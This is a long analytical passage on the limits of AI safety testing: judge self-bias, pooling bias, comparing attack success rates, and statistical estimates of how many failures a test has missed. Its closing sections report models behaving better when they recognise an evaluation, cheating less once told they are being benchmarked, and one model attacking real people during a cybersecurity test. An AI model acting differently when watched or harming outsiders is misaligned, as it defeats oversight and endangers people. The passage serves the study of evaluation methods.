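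They traced the bias to three sources: wrong answers in the answer key, the choice of subject matter and the style of writing. Wrong answers accounted for 67% of the bias in maths and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the answer key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and gets a point for it. Something similar could happen in a safety test. If a model doesn't recognise a certain kind of advice as dangerous, it may give that advice and then judge its own answer safe.

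The SILENCER method has the generators share topics, rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers. It then combines their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined result. On average, this cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Combining the tests produced most of the reduction in self-bias. In maths, sharing and checking lowered it from 0.121 to 0.100, and combining the tests lowered it to 0.022 even without weighting by agreement. This is probably because each model's own questions make up only a small share of a combined test. But weighting by agreement could give less weight to the one generator whose test included tools.

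### Do judges favour their own family?

Evidence from safety tests is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges. It found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how well each model behaved. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation of criminal behaviour by AI agents, found no such preference when four judges scored the same 374 turns. However, a judge and a tested model shared a provider in only five pairs, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

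Some apparent favouritism may be poor judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges with others of similar ability and found that self-preference on a set of maths problems fell by almost 99%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of the 11 models still showed significant self-preference.

Using a panel of judges from several companies makes it easier to check whether judges favour models from their own family. In *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, leaving out every judge from the tested model's company changed no ranking and moved no score by more than 0.016. A developer can easily run this check on any test with a mixed panel. However, it removes only the judges' bias towards their own family and does not change which cases the generator wrote.

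### How stable are Bloom's rankings?

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom's settings change how it ranks four Claude models on one behaviour, self-preferential bias. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement.

| Setting | Values tried | Kendall's *W* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
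| Maximum conversation length | 1, 2, 5 or 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Changing how much the evaluator (the model that runs the test) reasoned had the largest effect. A *W* of 0.38 across four rankings means the average correlation between pairs of rankings is only about 0.17. The *p*-value of 0.21 means that agreement at least this strong would occur about a fifth of the time if the rankings were random.

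Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to the other two settings, which seems generous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of bias in nearly every configuration, and with only four models, one model's consistent rank raises *W* considerably. If one model always came last and the other three were ordered randomly, *W* would average about 0.7. The values of 0.66 and 0.63 are therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four on these tests, but not that Bloom ranked the other three consistently.

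Bloom also reproduced the ranking of the four models in Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5. This is a useful check on the software, but the researchers had given Bloom examples that copied the system card's test, so the two results aren't independent. A developer who wants to rank models with Bloom could vary the settings in the same way and report only the differences that persist.

### Tests built from old models' failures

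Building a test from the cases that earlier models got wrong is another source of unfair rankings. People who evaluate search engines have long dealt with a similar problem. Nobody can read every document in a large collection, so they use *pooling*. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how organisers collect the top results from a number of search systems and people judge whether those documents are relevant. Everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant, which is the same assumption that the health official made about people missing from the diabetes register.

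A system that didn't contribute to the pool gets no credit for any relevant documents it finds that nobody has judged. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that contributed about 405 relevant documents no other system found. It scored 0.266 with those documents in the pool and would have scored 0.202 without them. The pool favoured documents containing words from the title of the search topic, and this system relied less on those words.

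Such errors can reverse a ranking. *BEIR* (2021), a collection of search benchmarks, compares search systems on scientific articles about COVID-19. ANCE, a neural system that matches text by meaning, scored 0.654, and BM25, a standard keyword method, scored 0.656. After the researchers judged the unlabeled documents in each system's top ten results, ANCE rose to 0.735 and BM25 to 0.668.

Pooling can also work very well. Voorhees and colleagues tested three neural systems on a 1999 collection whose pool was made before systems of that kind existed. People judged 3,842 more documents and found only 158 relevant ones. Adding these judgments left the ranking of 134 sets of search results almost unchanged, with a Kendall's τ above 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The original pool was unusually deep and varied, with 100 documents per topic from each of 71 sets of results, some of which involved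 people searching by hand. Researchers often check a pool for bias by removing the documents that only one system contributed and seeing how far that system's score falls, but Buckley and colleagues point out that this won't reveal a bias if all the systems are alike. The same check would miss the bias in a group of generators that all leave out tools.

The analogy with safety tests is close, but the error has the opposite sign. A search system outside the pool looks worse than it is because its relevant documents are missing, whereas a test of old failures makes a new model look safer than it is by leaving out that model's own failures.

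Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe. Each fails in 76 of the 1,000 relevant conversations, but only 20 of these are the same. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 76 failures, the new model will fail on 20 of them, or 26%, and the developer may wrongly announce a large improvement. Even the old model may seem to improve on a second run, because some of its failures were partly due to chance and won't happen again.

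In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this kind of problem in ordinary language tests. They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy examples. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the choice of filter could greatly change how the tested models ranked. In smaller experiments, tests that people had written to fool a particular model lowered that model's score disproportionately. The filtering also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on questions with doubtful answers. OR-Bench's hard set may have the same weakness, since volunteers considered many of its prompts harmful.

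The remedy from search evaluation is to add each new system's results to the pool. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) left out the results of one family of search systems at a time. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order across three datasets, though none in a fourth. Having a language model judge the missing documents removed all 19 errors. This was guaranteed because the complete pool was the standard of comparison, but it shows how much the omissions affected the rankings. In a safety evaluation, the developer would search for the new model's failures as hard as for the old one's and run both models on all the cases. In the example, the combined test would have 132 cases, and each model would fail on 76 of them.

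When nobody can judge the missing documents, search researchers can report a range. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes scoring them first as if all were relevant and then as if none were. The same calculation gave the range of 3.6% to 13.6% for the fraud test.

### When can attack success rates be compared?

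An *attack success rate* is the share of harmful goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, that an attacker achieves with a given model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each is a valid measurement of its quantity.

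Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two success rates that measure different things. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one got a single response. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response each time, an attacker who tries 392 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests 50 times against a version of Llama 2, using a setting that makes responses more random, they succeeded with 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in another study had a success rate of 88%, measured with a different judge.

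A failure rate can also be a poor measurement because some of the prompts aren't clearly harmful. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

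The judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate for both models. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

(share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of real failures flagged) × (1 − α)

where a "failure" is an attack that didn't work. Suppose attacks on two models both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first model, it flags 76% of successful attacks and 16% of unsuccessful ones, which gives a reported rate of 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second model looks much less safe, but the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, which studies rarely do.

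The most important requirement for generated tests is to state which distribution of harmful goals the failure rate is meant to represent. If Model A fails less often than Model B on the same 1,000 fraud items, with one attempt per item and an accurate judge, the developer can fairly say that A does better on this generator's mix of cases. To say that A is safer for users, the developer would have to show that the mix resembles real use or correct for the difference.

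Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these conditions to testing that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour, where a single case is enough.

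## How much of the range of failures has a test covered?

A developer who only wants examples of bad behaviour still needs to know when to stop looking, even though the sample needn't be representative. If 1,000 generated items have turned up eight kinds of failure, there could be one more kind to find or a hundred. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey the insects in a forest. Their estimators rely on repeat catches of the same species. If nearly every additional insect belongs to a species they have already caught, few common species can be left to find.

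The main methods for estimating this coverage are Good-Turing estimation, Chao's lower bound and capture-recapture. All three can work well, but they can also make a test look nearly complete when it has missed two fifths of the failures.

### Good-Turing estimation

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. They wanted the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. Their estimate is

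missing mass ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*

where *n* is the number of items and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 30 kinds of scam appear only once among the 1,000 fraud items, the next item has about a 3% chance of being a new kind of scam.

To see why, we can remove one item from the test and look for others of its kind. If there are none, the item would have been of a new kind had it come last. This happens only when a kind appears exactly once, so repeating the check for every item finds *f*<sub>1</sub> such items out of *n*. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*, because each check uses one item fewer than the full test.

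Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no more than

*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/*n*)

and no less than *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* minus the same margin and a further 1/*n*. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence the margin is 16 percentage points, so an estimate of 3% is compatible with anything up to 19%. The typical error is much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is at most 0.617/*n* even for the least favourable distribution, which is an error of about 2.5 points with 1,000 items.

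Even 2.5 points is a lot if the missing kinds of failure are rare and dangerous. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass can be relied on to have a small relative error. A developer may be able to say the missing mass is below a few percent, but not whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%.

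The guarantee also holds for a chosen subset of kinds, such as kinds of failure. If five kinds of failure appear once each among the 1,000 items, the next item has about a 0.5% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

Good-Turing assumes that the items are independent draws from one distribution, but generated items often aren't. When Bloom writes 50 scenarios as variations on ten ideas, no idea appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is 0% if each idea counts as a kind. With the diversity setting at 1, all 50 scenarios are meant to be separate ideas, and the estimate is 100%. Both figures reflect only the diversity setting. Removing near-duplicates has a similar effect, since it deletes the repeats that the method relies on. To use Good-Turing, a developer would have to run the generator afresh for each item and count the kinds before any filtering.

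### Chao's lower bound

The missing mass is a probability, and many rare kinds can have the same total probability as a few common ones. The statistician Anne Chao found a minimum for the number of unseen kinds:

unseen kinds ≥ *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>)

where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. The bound is for the expected counts, so chance can push the calculated figure above the true number.

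The formula comes from comparing how many kinds should appear zero, one and two times. If a kind turns up λ times on average in a test of this size, its chances of appearing zero, one and two times are about e<sup>−λ</sup>, λe<sup>−λ</sup> and λ²e<sup>−λ</sup>/2. If every kind has the same λ, the expected number of unseen kinds is exactly *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>). If some kinds are rarer than others, the true number is higher, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The derivation is valid only if the draws are independent, as with Good-Turing.

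*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) works through an example in which a language model is asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answers Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Good-Turing gives a missing mass of 3/15, or 20%, and Chao's formula gives a minimum of 9/4, or 2.25, unseen answers. The true missing mass in the example is 21%, very close to the Good-Turing estimate. It is made up of 21 unseen answers with a probability of 1% each, so Chao's minimum is about a tenth of the true number.

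Both estimates are unstable with so few answers. If one of the eight replies of "Saudi Arabia" had been "Qatar", the estimated missing mass would have fallen to 13% and the estimated number of unseen answers to 0.67. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the missing-mass estimate towards 50% when a sample consists largely of kinds seen once. The correction made estimates more stable in small samples with many rare kinds, but it can't add information missing from the sample.

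### What counts as a kind?

There is no agreed way to tell whether two fraud requests are of the same kind, whereas an ecologist can usually tell whether two beetles belong to the same species. The next table shows invented results for the same 1,000 items grouped in four different ways.

| Grouping | Kinds | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Unseen kinds (Chao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request or drifting conversation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | None |
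| Type of scam | 120 | 30 | 15 | 3% | At least 30 |
| Type of scam, victim and means of contact | 600 | 400 | 100 | 40% | At least 800 |
| Exact wording | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | Undefined |

Splitting kinds more finely never lowers the Good-Turing estimate, because a kind seen only once is still seen only once after the split. The developer can therefore get almost any answer by choosing the grouping. The right grouping depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If the model responds in the same way to every fake-invoice request, the developer doesn't need to separate those requests by victim. But if the model helps to defraud companies and not pensioners, grouping by type of scam is too coarse.

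Even when similarity is measured with numbers, someone has to choose a cutoff. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends Good-Turing to items with a distance between them, such as the distance between two embeddings. The estimate becomes the share of items that are further than *r* from every other item. As *r* increases, the share of items that look new falls from almost all to almost none.

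Overlapping groups are not a serious problem in themselves. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies the chance that a new item will closely resemble a kind seen exactly *k* times. When *k* is at least one, the leave-one-out estimate has a worst-case error of the same order whether similarity is exact or approximate. But this result doesn't cover unseen kinds, and it requires similarity to be defined in advance, so it no longer applies if a developer adjusts the clustering after seeing the items.

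Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Architecture of Errors* that published lists of model errors typically have 8 to 20 categories, even when the lists cover hundreds of thousands of errors. They warn that these categories depend on how finely a researcher chose to divide the errors, and may not match the underlying ways a model fails. So a test that reaches every category on such a list could still miss many distinct failures within those categories.

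### Capture-recapture with two generators

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the fish. In the same way, a developer could run two generators and count the types of failure that both find. If the first finds *n*<sub>1</sub> types, the second finds *n*<sub>2</sub> and they share *m*, the estimated total is

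*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which assumes that a failure type found by one generator is no more likely than any other to be found by the other generator.

Suppose there are 100 types of failure, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each generator has an 80% chance of finding each easy type and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. The generators work independently of each other. On average, the results are as follows.

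| | Easy types | Hard types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First generator finds | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Second generator finds | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Both find | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| At least one finds | 48 | 9.5 | 57.5 |
| Neither finds | 2 | 40.5 | 42.5 |

The estimate is 45 × 45/32.5, or about 62 types of failure. The developer has found 57 or 58 and would conclude that about five remain, when about 42 do. The test has covered 58% of the types, although the estimate implies 92%.

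The estimate is too low because the same types of failure are easy for both generators to find. Their results overlap heavily even though they have found nearly all of only the easy types. Because different models' outputs are so similar, two generated tests are more likely to give an estimate that is too low than one that is too high. But the estimate can also be too high. If the second generator had an 80% chance of finding each type that was hard for the first and a 10% chance of finding each type that was easy for it, they would share only 8 types and the estimate would be about 253.

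Estimating the two groups separately would correctly give 50 easy types and 50 hard ones. But the developer would have to know which types are hard, including those nobody has found. The generators would also find so few hard types that about 60% of the time they would have none in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

A better remedy is a second source that finds every type with the same probability. If that probability were 45% for both easy and hard types, the second source would find about 20 of the types the first generator found, and the estimate would be 100. Only one of the two sources needs to have this uniform probability.

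More runs would also improve the estimate, if each run were an independent attempt with unchanged chances of finding each type. After ten runs, each generator would have found nearly all the easy types and about 65% of the hard ones, and the estimate would rise to about 96. But the two generators together would already have found about 94 of the 100 types, leaving only about six to estimate.

The developer must also match the failures correctly. If the developer missed a fifth of the shared types because the two generators worded them differently, *m* would fall to 26 and the estimate would rise to 78. That is closer to the true number, but only by accident. Finer clustering usually raises the estimate too, since it leaves fewer matches between the lists.

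### Failures that a generator cannot produce

Suppose there are 20 more types of failure, all involving software tools, and neither generator ever writes an item with tools. The total is now 120 types, but the counts in the table of finds and the estimate of 62 stay the same. More runs would not help, because each run has zero chance of finding the added types.

Good-Turing has the same limit, because it estimates only how much of the generator's own output has yet to appear. If the fraud generator wrote 100,000 items instead of 1,000, fewer and fewer would be new, and the estimated missing mass would approach zero. But the test would still have no items with tools, which account for 40 of the model's 76 failures in real use.

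Even for kinds that the generator can write, the missing mass that Good-Turing estimates is a share of the generator's output, not of real use. Suppose a certain scam makes up one in 10,000 generated items but 5% of real fraud conversations. A test of 1,000 generated items has a 90% chance of omitting it. The omission adds only 0.01 percentage points to the missing mass, but it means the test doesn't cover 5% of real fraud conversations.

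*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives an example of such omissions from a working system of AI agents. The system's developers reviewed 15 incidents and found that their audit, as it stood before each one, could not have fully prevented any of them and would have given partial warning of two. This is unsurprising, because incidents are by definition the problems that got past the defences. More usefully, the review showed that 12 of the 15 involved a dimension the audit had never considered, so greater effort within the existing categories would not have caught them. After the developers added new checks, the audit could at least partly block repeats of 13 of the 15.

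### Software testing as species discovery

Software engineers have used these estimators for years with *fuzzers*, programs that try to make other software fail by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the software as a species. The Good-Turing method then estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path, which helps an engineer decide whether to keep fuzzing for another week.

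Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL's inputs aren't independent. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths, and automated searches for model failures often build on earlier successes too.

However, fuzzing has an advantage over safety testing because instrumentation records exactly which path an input takes, so there is no argument about what counts as a species. Böhme's hypothesis is also limited to species "within the fuzzer's search space", which excludes behaviour that the fuzzer can't trigger.

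The accuracy of these methods on large programs is still in doubt. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, note that nobody knows how much of a large real program is reachable, so researchers have mostly checked the estimators on small programs. They plan to test 12 estimators, including several of Chao's, on artificial programs whose reachable parts are known, but their paper has only the design and no results yet. They also plan to vary the sampling unit, the period over which the engineer pools results. Earlier work used 15 minutes, but 5 or 60 would be just as reasonable, and a reliable estimate shouldn't depend on the choice. A safety developer could run a similar check by counting kinds of failure per item, per batch and per run and comparing the estimates.

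Good-Turing can also help decide how to divide a testing budget between generators. Bubeck and colleagues designed their method with operators of electricity networks in mind, who can't simulate every possible fault in the few minutes available. They propose using several programs to choose faults, because a single program tends to concentrate on a few of the dangerous ones. Their algorithm estimates each program's missing mass of dangerous faults, adds a bonus for uncertainty and draws the next fault from the program with the highest total. With several language models as generators, this would direct more testing to the one most likely to produce a new kind of failure. The method needs only a rough comparison between generators, so errors in the estimates do less harm than they would in a claim about coverage.

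### Wearable sensors and hospital records

Seeing a kind once is seldom enough to measure how a model handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a threshold τ and ask how much of real use falls in states with fewer than τ examples:

*B*<sub>n</sub>(τ) = the sum of *P*(*x*) over all states *x* with fewer than τ examples

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability of state *x* in use. When τ = 1, the measure is the ordinary missing mass. It was applied to data from wearable motion sensors and to 275 hospital admissions, and in each about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples.

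The paper presents this as Good-Turing estimation, but Pal and colleagues calculated the results by treating each state's share of the sample as its true probability. A state that never appears then has a probability of zero, so the blind spot would always be zero at τ = 1. The difference is small at τ = 5, where their method counts the data in states with at most four examples and Good-Turing would count those with at most five. The 95% therefore reasonably describes how thinly the data are spread, but it doesn't estimate what is missing.

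It also depends heavily on the definition of a state. In one of the sensor datasets, 1,533 short recordings covered 14 activities, an average of 110 per activity. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of states to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The 95% figure came from a still finer division. For the hospital data, a state was the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. There are thousands of such codes, so in 275 admissions most are bound to be rare. The agreement between the two domains probably results from dividing both datasets very finely, and is weak evidence about wearables or hospitals.

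### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as often.

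Such forecasts start from the Good-Toulmin formula. For a second sample as large as the first, it predicts *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> + *f*<sub>3</sub> − … new kinds. For a sample *t* times as large, the formula multiplies each *f*<sub>k</sub> by *t*<sup>k</sup>, so small errors become very large when *t* is well above 1. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that gives less weight to the later terms.

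Li and colleagues' estimates changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). When they hid part of the data and predicted it from the rest, the predictions were close. However, these checks only extrapolated to samples up to three times as large, while the published totals rely on extrapolating to samples 100 times as large.

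Some of those totals contradict each other. Li and colleagues also counted a broader group of mathematical results, which included lemmas, laws and formulas as well as everything with "theorem" in its name. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, they estimated a total of 515 theorems but only 478 results in the broader group. For Mistral 7B, they estimated a total of 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of any kind. A part can't be larger than the whole, so errors of several hundred are possible even with a large sample and an outside database to define each kind.

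The estimates also rose when the prompt was clearer or the sampling settings allowed more variety. They therefore describe what a model would write with a particular prompt and settings, which may be much less than the knowledge stored in it. An estimate of the failures that a generator could write would have the same limitation, and a new prompt could produce kinds of failure that the old estimate did not account for.

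### Agent logs and safety tests

No study seems to have applied any of these estimators to a generated safety test. Developers who report coverage usually count categories from a fixed list. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories its search activated. That count can't reveal a category missing from the list.

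The best recent test of capture-recapture on AI systems is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026). It estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from every log, rather than how many failures a test missed. The paper also mentions two uses closer to safety testing. Hirashima applied capture-recapture to language models' security audits of web applications, and Kansal used it to count labelling errors found by several model judges. Kansal's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

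In Theodoro's main experiment, two telemetry systems recorded the agents' actions as they happened, and the final state of the environment showed what the agents had changed. A separate ledger kept the true number of actions. Theodoro shut down both telemetry relays partway through each run and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so about 7% of the actions were missing from every record except the ledger. Theodoro estimated the total number of actions from the overlap between the telemetry and the final state.

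The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly because calls were late or the computer had gone to sleep. If all 23 count as misses, 269 of 300 is too low to show that the method met its 90% target. But 20 of the 23 had complete records, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those, so the exclusions probably removed few failures of the method.

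Four earlier studies simulated missing records by deleting them from complete logs, and the intervals often missed the true number without becoming noticeably wider. Theodoro derives six conditions from the results. The table's last column, which is not part of Theodoro's study, gives an equivalent for generated tests.

| Condition for agent logs | Intervals containing the true number when it failed | Equivalent for generated tests |
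|---|---|---|
| No available counter numbers every action | Not applicable, since a counter would replace the estimate | No complete list of failure types exists |
| Records of the same action match exactly | 89% in one environment, 40% in another | Someone can tell when two sources have found the same failure |
| At least two logs list every action individually, and no log loses a batch together | 76% with an unlisted batch tool, 34% to 61% with batch losses | At least two sources can reach every type of failure, and find each type separately |
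| One record is of a different kind from the others | 4%, using telemetry alone | One source is not a language model |
| That record shows the actions the other logs lost as often as the rest | 19% | That source finds the failures the generators miss as easily as those they find |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% | The interval allows for whole groups of related failures to be missing |

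Using two language models would break the fourth condition and probably the fifth. The 4% result is the closest parallel to using two similar generators. Both telemetry systems had failed at the same time, so their overlap was weak evidence of what both had missed. The estimate was on average 54 actions too low in runs of 316 to 353.

A statistician can't check any of the conditions from the estimate itself. Adding a third list lets them model dependence between pairs of lists, but the total still rests on an assumption the data can't test. Theodoro recommends reviewing how the system was built. For a safety test, this would mean asking which situations each generator can write and which ones they are all likely to omit.

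A developer can also report how the estimated total changes with the assumed dependence between the lists. Theodoro measures dependence by an odds ratio, which is the true number of failures missing from both lists divided by the number that capture-recapture predicts. The ratio is 1 if the lists are independent. In half of the live runs, it was between 0.83 and 1.29. In the example with 100 types of failure, it is 42.5/4.8, or almost 9. If the developer allowed for any ratio from 1 to 10, the estimated total would range from 62 to about 106. That range includes the true total of 100, but not the total of 120 when failures with tools are added.

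## How many failures are missed even in the cases that are tested?

Coverage estimates concern failures that a test never reached, but a test can also miss failures in the kinds of case it includes. The model may behave well during the test and badly in use, or it may misbehave during the test without the judge detecting it. In the fraud example, 36 of the model's 76 failures occur in direct requests and drifting conversations, the two kinds of case that the generator wrote. The test probably won't find all 36.

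### Reach, appearance and detection

To find a failure, a test must include that kind of case, the model must misbehave when tested on it, and the judge must flag the response. Recall is the product of three shares:

recall = P(reached) × P(appears, if reached) × P(flagged, if reached and appears)

Suppose that 80% of the reached failures appear again under test and that the judge flags 85% of those. Both figures are only illustrations.

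| Step | Share that gets through | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| All failures in real use | | 76 |
| The test includes that kind of case | 47% | 36 |
| The model fails when tested | 80% | 28.8 |
| The judge flags the failure | 85% | 24.5 |

Recall is 24.5/76, or about 32%. A perfect judge would raise it only to 38%. Adding realistic items with tools would raise it to 68%, if those failures appeared and were flagged at the same rates.

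The shares can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each share describes the failures that got through the previous step. But developers often measure their judge on a separate set of transcripts, and the share it catches there may not hold for the failures that the tests reached. Suppose the 85% came from direct requests, where a single reply shows the harm, and the judge catches only 60% of failures in drifting conversations. Since 30 of the 36 reached failures are in drifting conversations, the judge would catch 64% of the 36, and recall would be 24%.

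The 47% is also a generous estimate. It includes every failure in drifting conversations as reached because the test has 100 items of that kind, but those items may resemble only a few of the real conversations.

### Chance differences between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail in a situation once and pass the next time. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times. Scenarios with a very high or very low average score got nearly the same score every time, while those with a middling average varied a lot. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a scenario can't average close to 10 unless almost all its scores are high. But arithmetic doesn't explain the variation in the middling scenarios, which could have scored 5 every time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that small differences in the conversation can make these scenarios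 score high or low.

Running each test several times finds most of the failures that a single run misses by chance. Suppose that, of the 36 reached failures, 24 occur in every run and 12 occur in 40% of runs. A single run of each test would show 24 + 4.8 = 28.8 failures on average, which is the 80% in the table. Five runs of each would show about 35 of the 36 at least once.

Chance affects an estimated failure rate much less than it affects recall. If the model fails 40% of the time in a certain kind of situation, it will fail in about 12 of 30 such situations in use and about 12 of the 30 in a test. Only about five situations will produce a failure both times, but the test's estimate of the failure rate will still be right on average.

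### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test is a more serious problem, because the measured failure rate will be too low and repeating the test won't correct it. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published new evidence in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives both results. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some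 properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected.

The 96% shows how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, but not how often it concluded that it was or whether it then behaved differently. A low figure wouldn't be reassuring either, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% of evaluations and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

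The effect on recall depends on how much the failure rate changes when the model believes it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this in one environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

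If *a* is the share of would-be failures in which the model recognises the test, and *r* is the chance that such a failure still appears, the share that appears is

1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

For Fable 5.2, *r* was about 7/34, or 0.2. A model with that *r* would still show 80% of its failures if it recognised a quarter of the tests, but only 20% if it recognised all of them. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, chosen because an earlier study had found that the added line was the most telling change. The 34% baseline may also be too low, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test before anyone told it.

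Developers seldom publish such comparisons. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal states review the transcripts of its automated audit, and a judge then scored them. The judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

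A model's belief that it is being tested can go along with more failures as well as fewer, so a developer can't correct measured failure rates by adding a fixed amount to each. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

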